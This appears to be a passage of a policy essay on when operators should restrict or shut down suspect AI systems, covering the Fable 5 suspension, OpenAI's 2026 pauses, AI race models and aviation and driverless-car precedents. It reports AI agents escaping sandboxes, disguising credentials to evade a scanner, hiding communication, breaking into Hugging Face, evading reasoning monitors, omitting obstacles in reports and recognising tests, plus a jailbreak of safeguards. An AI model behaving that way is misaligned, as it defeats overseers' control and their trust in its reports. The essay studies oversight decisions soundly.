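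The more the operator would learn by keeping the system in restricted service, the better offline tests must be to justify withdrawing it. In the earlier example, with a loss of 1,000, restriction was worth only 2 if its signal was too weak to affect the decision. Withdrawing the system temporarily, which reduces its later value by a fifth, is then better if offline tests catch more than about 37 per cent of dangerous cases. If restricted service would itself catch half of them, the tests must catch about 69 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratory is completely secure and that neither the tests nor restricted service raises false alarms.

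Researchers can also study a model's internals. They can inspect its stored weights without running it, but most of this work requires running the model because it examines numerical patterns that appear as the model processes a task. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An operator could use the same method to check whether a suspect system's good results depend on it recognising the test. Finding no change in behaviour would be weaker evidence than finding one, because researchers may have found only some of the relevant patterns.

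Investigators can test some explanations without running the model. If they suspect that a faulty software library opened the connections, they can run the library by itself. Reproducing the connections this way would be better evidence of a harmless cause than several months under restriction without incident.

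## What a shutdown costs and how far it can be undone

Offline tests take days or weeks, and the system earns nothing while it is out of service. It is harder to say how much of its value returns when the operator restarts it. The worked example assumed, for illustration only, that a temporary shutdown destroys a fifth of the system's later value.

An operator who keeps the weights can restore the model exactly, but how much of her business she recovers depends on what others did while the system was off. Customers may have signed contracts with a competitor or rebuilt their products around another model, and a rival may have released a better one.

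With the same perfect signal as before, a temporary shutdown is the better choice only if it destroys less than this share of the system's later value:

| Loss if control is lost | Compared with restriction | Compared with full operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Never better | 12% |
| 3,000 | 2.5% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 7% | Any share |
| 10,000 | 20% | Any share |

If losing control would cause a loss of 3,000, an operator who can restrict the system should do so unless a shutdown would sacrifice almost nothing. An operator who cannot restrict it should shut it down, even if that would halve its later value. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a model from all its customers because it could not carry out a narrower restriction.

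### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order was an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according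 to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

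The suspicion concerned misuse, and nobody claimed that Fable 5 was pursuing aims of its own. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

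When Anthropic withdrew the models, it restricted them without fully shutting them down. Customers lost access, but testing continued, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards. The episode provides useful evidence about the losses from taking a popular model out of service, but little about the hazard of a misaligned one.

Service returned in stages. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it.

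### What came back

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so some customers lost a little of what they had been paying for even though Fable 5 was available again.

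Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, report significant ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Some of Anthropic's commitments extended work it was already doing with the government, so the suspension was not their only cause. Still, they show that an operator may be unable to restart a system on the old terms when somebody else has to approve the restart.

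Revenue figures suggest that the suspension caused a modest and mostly temporary loss. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, but almost all of the suspension was in the second quarter, when growth was faster. The news report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a dip in June's growth largely to the government's order and says growth has since rebounded.

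The later slowdown had other possible causes. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing puts the effect of price cuts and contractual discounts between the two quarters at about $600 million. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) also mentions seasonal demand and growing competition. By its figures, monthly revenue growth was only 4 per cent in September, more than two months after Fable 5 came back.

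Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that Fable 5 accounted for 11 per cent of companies' spending on Anthropic two months after its release. If it would have earned that share of the second quarter's average daily revenue on each of the 19 days, the direct loss from the suspension was roughly $270 million, or 2.3 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The true figure could be higher because revenue was growing quickly and June was probably above the average, or lower because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many customers could switch to them.

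Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, which uses spending data from a payments company, 43.5 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. Many of them may have been paying for other Anthropic models, so the figure does not show whether they returned to Fable 5.

Usage-based payment probably makes such losses both faster and easier to reverse. In the first half of 2026, 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from usage rather than subscriptions. A customer who pays by usage can stop on the day of a shutdown and resume when service returns, without cancelling anything. An operator whose customers sign yearly contracts might lose little during a short shutdown but much more if it lasted into the renewal season.

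Some of the time Fable 5 lost could not be made up. Anthropic released its cheaper Opus 5 in late July, and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable 5. The suspension took up roughly two fifths of the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Opus 5. An AI model may be its developer's best product for only a few months, so weeks lost at the start can matter more than the same number of weeks lost at a mine.

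It is hard to tell whether the suspension also weakened demand for Fable 5 after its return. Its share of corporate spending stopped growing at 11 per cent, but the model was expensive, and OpenAI released a cheaper competitor in July. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, also blamed data-retention rules that he said the Trump administration had imposed. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes keeping customers' data for 30 days as the company's own policy, adopted to help investigate misuse.

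Damage to trust is even harder to measure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that customers trust Anthropic less.

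Together, these figures suggest a loss of later value well below the fifth assumed in the worked example. But they come from a 19-day withdrawal of one new model by a company that could offer its customers close substitutes. An operator that had only one product, or that needed six months to investigate, could lose far more.

### A restriction has to exist before it is needed

A partial restriction can be used only if someone has built it before it is needed, whatever an order or a company policy says. After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for checking users' nationality.

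Preparation can make a shutdown easier to undo. Mythos 5 already had a short list of known customers, so the department could reopen it by naming organisations instead of sorting individual users. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 had no comparable list and stayed off for another five days.

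The worked example gives a rough value for having a restriction ready. With a loss of 1,000 and a perfect signal, being able to restrict the system adds 12. It adds the most, nearly 18, when the loss is about 1,300, because full operation and a temporary shutdown are then equally poor substitutes for restriction. An operator has to build the restriction before she knows whether she will need it. If one system in ten ever comes under suspicion, the 12 she gains at a loss of 1,000 is worth 1.2 in advance, and she should build the restriction if it costs less than that.

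She cannot prepare for every possible order, so she should start with the restrictions that fit the dangers she considers most likely. Nationality checks would have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens, but they would not help against a model that opened outside connections by itself. For that danger, she would need to be able to remove individual permissions and move customers to an older model at short notice. Anthropic had built part of what is needed to move customers, since Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

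An order that restricted uses instead of nationalities might have been easier to carry out. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order barred all foreign nationals from using the model for any purpose. Anthropic's classifiers already sorted requests by subject, so the company could perhaps have blocked all cybersecurity work while it investigated. It is unknown whether the government would have accepted this.

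The Atlantic Council also points out that companies may stop disclosing information to the government's testers if it can lead to enforcement. A shutdown based on weak evidence could then leave the authorities with worse information about the next suspect system. The think tank recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer. It also proposes that emergency orders require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence.

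### What users lose

Much of the harm from a shutdown falls on the people who rely on the system, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT allowed an early measurement of it. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the chatbot in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries, to separate the effect of the ban from anything that affected programmers everywhere.

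Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, a loss of roughly one working day per programmer. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that more people used tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people using ChatGPT again rather than learning to work without it. Fable 5's users couldn't get around the shutdown this way because Anthropic had switched off access everywhere, but they could still use other models.

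*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed result. In the short term, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The drop by half in the first paper is therefore a poor general estimate of how much people depend on AI. It also dates from when chatbots were new, and AI now writes much more of the code at many companies.

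Outages provide a different kind of evidence because nobody times them in response to users' behaviour. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies with fresh news. This suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to interpret news and delayed or skipped trades when it was unavailable.

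Neither kind of study gives the full cost of a long shutdown. People have no time to adapt to an outage of a few hours, so extending its hourly cost over several weeks would exaggerate the damage. But customers rarely change supplier because of one outage, so these studies also leave out the cost of losing customers permanently. An operator can reduce both losses by giving notice and keeping an older model available, if the danger develops slowly enough to allow it.

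### When a rival keeps going

A company may win back lost customers with a better product, but a lost lead over a rival could be permanent. Fear of losing that lead may stop anyone from waiting for evidence at all. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines this possibility with a model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks.

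Tan starts from a standard options model, in which high uncertainty favours waiting. Tan also cites work by Weeds showing that even rivals in a winner-takes-all race may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough. In those models, a country that waits avoids the losses from its rival's mistakes. Tan changes this by adding a global catastrophe that hurts both countries, whichever one causes it.

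A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the first country to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 100 after investing 20, and the second gets nothing. Deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each country 2,000. A warning shot, such as a serious accident short of catastrophe, might then raise the estimated chance to 20 per cent:

| What a country can expect | 10% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
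|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −120 | −320 |
| Its rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is terrible, but it is still 80 better than going second. Both countries bear the same expected loss from catastrophe whichever goes first, so only the prize and the investment affect the comparison. Tan therefore argues that warning shots will not deter anyone. In the table, the accident makes both outcomes worse by 200 and leaves the gap unchanged. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which countries race even though deployment has a negative expected value. Here, at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, it runs from 20 to 220.

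The cancellation holds only if the rival deploys anyway. If a country were sure that its rival would wait, it would compare −120 with 0 and wait too. So in the simplified version, it is also stable for both countries to wait, as long as each trusts the other. A warning shot could help them reach that outcome by persuading both governments that neither wants to go first. Verification also helps, because a country that can see its rival waiting has less reason to fear being second.

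Tan offers two ways to restore the value of waiting. One is to reward the country that comes second. In the example, a prize of 80 or more would remove the reason to hurry. The other is to impose a private cost on whoever deploys if disaster follows. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, that cost would have to exceed 800 for its expected value to outweigh the 80 gained by going first.

Liability could also help a warning shot stop the race. A liability of 500 has an expected cost of 50 when the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, which is too little to stop the race. If an accident raises the estimated chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost rises to 100 and going first is no longer worthwhile. The money would be hard to collect, because nobody could sue after a true catastrophe and no court can easily impose damages on a major power. A government could instead require companies to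 buy insurance or post a bond before deployment, but rival governments would have to do the same.

As evidence of a race, Tan points to the growth of AI investment in the United States and China and to the closure of safety teams such as OpenAI's Superalignment group in 2024. Both fit the model, but they could also have simpler explanations, such as companies underestimating the danger or expecting large profits.

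### Promising both safety and speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a leading developer could limit the danger without losing its lead. The regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling of about 1 per cent, and sets a deadline so that no milestone in AI development arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month figure is based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped moving.

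The paper's scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30. Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the risk has to be halved nearly six times. At the research productivity fitted to the group's judgments, each halving takes almost three months with all of the developer's computing power, for a total of 17.2 months.

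Those 17.2 months exceed the 12 months of permitted delay but fit within the full 30. Since 17.2 is 57 per cent of 30, safety research would have to be at least 57 per cent as productive as the fitted estimate. This is a minimum for any policy, because the developer also needs computing power to build the more capable models. If the rival could catch up in six months, the total would fall to 24 months and the minimum would rise to 72 per cent.

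The paper mainly proposes doing safety research first and then repeating the development path the developer would have followed at full speed. This is possible because the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, it quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research.

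The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Putting all spare computing power into safety leaves customers without service for the first two years and lowers the five-year value of services by 13 per cent. At the fitted productivity, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and lowers that value by only 4.1 per cent.

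These figures are calculated from judgments rather than measurements. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the rival's year all come from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The model also leaves out the rival's choices. A real rival might speed up when it saw the leader pause, or steal the leader's work and catch up in less than a year. If it did, a promise that looked safe at the start could fail partway through, after the leader had given up much of its lead.

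### Stopping one system instead of a whole programme

Tan's race and the ceiling-and-deadline calculation both concern AI development as a whole. An operator who stops one suspect system usually gives up much less. Even if Anthropic had halted all its research for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, it would have lost only about 5 per cent of a 12-month lead. In fact, its other models stayed in service, and it released Opus 5 within a month of Fable 5's return.

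A developer loses more by shutting down a suspect system if that system helps to build its successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a rule that makes a developer use an older model for its research, which is roughly what happens when it switches off its newest one. In the scenario, research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast between the first milestone and the last. Going back a tenth of that distance would slow research by about a fifth. In a month without the newest model, the developer would then lose about six days of progress, compared with 30 if the whole programme stopped.

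A misalignment finding may be harder to confine to one system than a misuse finding. The order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5 because the two shared an underlying model, but Anthropic's other models were unaffected. If investigators traced deceptive behaviour to a training method, every model trained the same way would become suspect. The operator could no longer rely on an older model from the same family as a backup, and the shutdown could spread to the whole programme. Keeping a backup that was trained differently, or bought from another company, would limit the disruption.

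In Tan's race, the expected loss from a catastrophe cancelled out because the rival was going to cause the same danger anyway. But if a particular system has a 10 per cent chance of causing its own country a catastrophic loss of 2,000, switching it off avoids an expected loss of 200, whatever danger the rival's systems pose. This is worth doing even if it gives the rival an advantage worth 80. The argument for racing applies again only if the rival would then run a system with the same flaw, for instance because it had copied the model.

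Shutting down one model may not prevent misuse, because attackers can switch to another. Anthropic's tests suggest that anyone who wanted the capability in Amazon's report could have obtained it from other companies' models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm while customers bore the full disruption. Before ordering a shutdown, a government that suspects a model of enabling misuse should therefore compare it with what attackers can already use. This comparison is much less relevant for a system suspected of trying to escape, because other models' capabilities do not make that system any safer to run.

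## Do decision-makers go on from restriction to shutdown?

An operator with a working switch, an affordable shutdown and clear evidence may still leave the system on. In the worked example, a temporary shutdown is better than restriction if the chance that nobody acts on bad news at the review date is more than about 19 per cent. Nobody has measured that chance for AI developers. But OpenAI restricted its own systems several times in 2026 and published accounts of what it did, and regulators of aircraft and driverless cars have faced similar decisions.

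### Shlegeris's prediction

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company whose AI agents do much of its research. The company catches one of them abandoning its task and trying to start an unmonitored copy of itself. Some employees want to withdraw the model. Others answer that models do odd things all the time, that this one may have been imitating stories about rogue AI, and that a rival is close behind. Shlegeris thought the employees who want to keep the model might well win. He discussed the same argument on the Consistently Candid podcast, in *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*.

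He claims only that a withdrawal is far from certain, so one withdrawal would not prove him wrong. He reasons that a single escape attempt is ambiguous and a capable model is expensive to give up. The best test would therefore be a case where a model that earns a lot of money tries to escape while in ordinary use.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's first pause of the year went much as supporters of restriction would hope. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods and was testing it internally, with limited access and some monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It followed a public benchmark's instructions instead, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment that was supposed to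 keep it off the internet) and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it went looking for other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its login token, it disguised the token and openly stated that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

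The pause was informative because the engineers worked on recorded failures instead of waiting to see whether a month passed without incident. It also caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the model. But OpenAI doesn't say what result would have led it to retire the model. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI also could not take back what the model had posted on GitHub. It closed the page quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. This did no harm, but it shows how little time an operator has to act once a system reaches the outside world.

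### Two weeks in July

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents in training discovered they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and then found they could reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

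On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began to stop the evaluations only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual use of credentials. It later quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. If nobody runs that model any more, the quarantine is a full but reversible shutdown.

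OpenAI moved from a weaker measure to a stronger one, but this took 14 days, and the break-in happened during that time. The early measures fixed a server. Nobody in charge of them seems to have asked whether the agents were dangerous, which in Gruetzemacher's terms means treating an adversary as an accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In the worked example, the operator receives the signal herself, whereas at OpenAI one team had part of it and another team made the decision.

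The monitoring that had helped with the long-horizon model did not prevent this, because OpenAI had focused it on internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs, and it did not cover every evaluation.

### August and the Critical threshold

The attack led to much broader restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research that could involve running code or using tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

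A second concern arose on 7 August. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

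OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, modelled on the July attack, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in 56 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

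In this case the restriction ended because the evidence was favourable. How much that evidence proves depends on whether Astra recognised the test. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra was highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Monitoring now adds roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company of OpenAI's size can bear these costs, so they don't show what it would do if a restriction threatened its main product.

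### September and afterwards

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the internet again, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. This was the broadest restriction in the sequence. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's announcement of the restart mentions training and internal use, so customers probably kept their access throughout.

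During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

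A deliberate search for escapes is far more informative than 11 days without an incident. But each new route the agents found was also a reason to suspect that others remained. On 22 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

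OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

According to the GPT-6.2 system card, which thezvi quotes, the new model performs about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In some tests, it is also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI improved on the version it had held back. But OpenAI held that version back for two faults, one of which was poor communication about its work, and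 the replacement is worse in this respect than the model customers already had.

### How the prediction has held up

OpenAI gave up more in 2026 than Shlegeris's imagined company did. It stopped evaluations, quarantined a model, twice paused training and delayed a flagship product. But it did not, in any of these accounts, withdraw a model from customers because of the model's behavior.

GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to the case he had in mind. Agents running the model took part in the July attack, reproducing an exploit and copying private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. Its explanation is that the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and that the safeguards customers had at the time would have prevented the attack. This may be right, but it is based on tests the company itself ran after the attack.

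OpenAI therefore took its strongest measures against models that nobody was paying for. Shlegeris's argument about cost predicts this pattern. Another possible explanation is that models are more dangerous in training and testing, where they run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's response to a valuable model that tried to escape while serving customers would separate the two explanations, but none of these incidents involved such a model.

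The sequence is more worrying for anyone who relies on restriction to lead to shutdown. After each pause, OpenAI found faults, repaired them and resumed. Repair can be the right response to a fault, but if the response to every fault is a repair, none will lead to a shutdown. In its published accounts, OpenAI doesn't name a finding that would have ended any of these programmes.

### Pledges to pause

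Both leading developers had written rules about when to stop. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that match that level. OpenAI fixed this trigger in advance and could argue that it kept to it. But the rule leads to a restriction, which ends when OpenAI is satisfied with its own safeguards. By late October, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical level, to ordinary subscribers and charging developers half its predecessor's price.

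The company also began rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to cover training and internal use better, which would make the rules stricter. But an operator who rewrites her triggers when they are about to apply can also weaken them, as Adner and Levinthal warned about product teams. The existing framework already allows for weaker rules, since OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

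In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Tan expects that the pressure to carry on will be strongest in a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when it would have mattered most.

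Yet Anthropic did pause some of its work that summer, after its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. So Anthropic, despite its weaker pledge, restricted itself in much the same way as the company whose rule still required a halt. Both restrictions were short and affected research more than customers, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a pause meant falling behind.

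### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if this happened. The 737 MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on a software fix. This very mild restriction depended on crews recognising the fault and reacting quickly.

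*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a risk assessment that the FAA made soon afterwards. The agency estimated that if the software was not corrected, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths, but it did not ground the aircraft. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

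The estimate seems damning, but it could also make a short wait look safe. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the nearly 5,000 aircraft that airlines had ordered. If the estimate covers a full fleet over 40 years and the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft flying, the chance of a second crash in the next four months was only about 1 per cent. A cruder calculation, which extrapolates from the one crash in the 17 months since the first delivery, puts that chance at about 21 per cent. One crash is weak evidence, but such a large gap was a reason to doubt the lower figure.

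The FAA had a numerical estimate, a fix on the way and full authority to ground the aircraft. It still waited too long, probably because it trusted its restriction to work. As in the earlier threshold examples, an operator who underestimates the hazard that remains while a suspect AI system is restricted will demand too much evidence before shutting the system down.

The 737 MAX programme survived its grounding. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months and a software redesign. Boeing lost many billions of dollars, but airlines could not easily switch because they had few alternatives and faced long delivery queues. AI customers can usually switch more easily.

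### Cruise

California's regulators moved faster against Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 18 August 2023, after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

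On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It cited the danger to the public and said the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. According to the suspension order, officials first learned of the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise and General Motors later commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also found that Cruise had failed to plainly tell officials about the dragging.

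Halving the fleet roughly halved the number of chances for an accident, but it did not change how each car behaved after a collision. A cap on the number of customers or copies has the same weakness when the suspicion is about how an AI system itself behaves. The first restriction also left the regulator dependent on the company for evidence, and it escalated after getting that evidence from another source.

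Even the suspension was partial, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The final shutdown was therefore a commercial decision by the owner, more than a year after the regulator acted.

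### Experiments on stopping

Laboratory experiments can separate a reluctance to stop from the politics of a particular company. In *Learning to Wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested whether people follow the kind of threshold rule that McDonald and Siegel derived. Participants watched the value of an investment move at random and chose when to pay a fixed cost to take it. The opportunity could vanish at any moment. The best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain premium.

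The researchers compared one setting with a low premium, two with a medium premium and one with a high premium. In the low setting, people invested close to the right moment on average. In the others, they invested too early, although they waited longer when the premium was higher. By the last block of 20 rounds, they were close to the best policy.

It is encouraging that the participants learned, but they could do so because they made the same decision many times and soon saw the result. The operator of a suspect AI system may face her decision only once. Mistakes in the experiment also had limited consequences, since a participant who waited until the opportunity vanished lost only a possible gain.

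Sandri, Schade, Musshoff and Odening (2010) studied the opposite decision in *Holding on for too long?* Entrepreneurs and non-entrepreneurs held a project with uncertain returns and chose when to give it up for a liquidation payment. They kept it longer than they would have under an ordinary profit test. Waiting is partly rational here, as in Dixit's model of a firm that rides out losses, but participants tended to wait even longer than the option's value justified.

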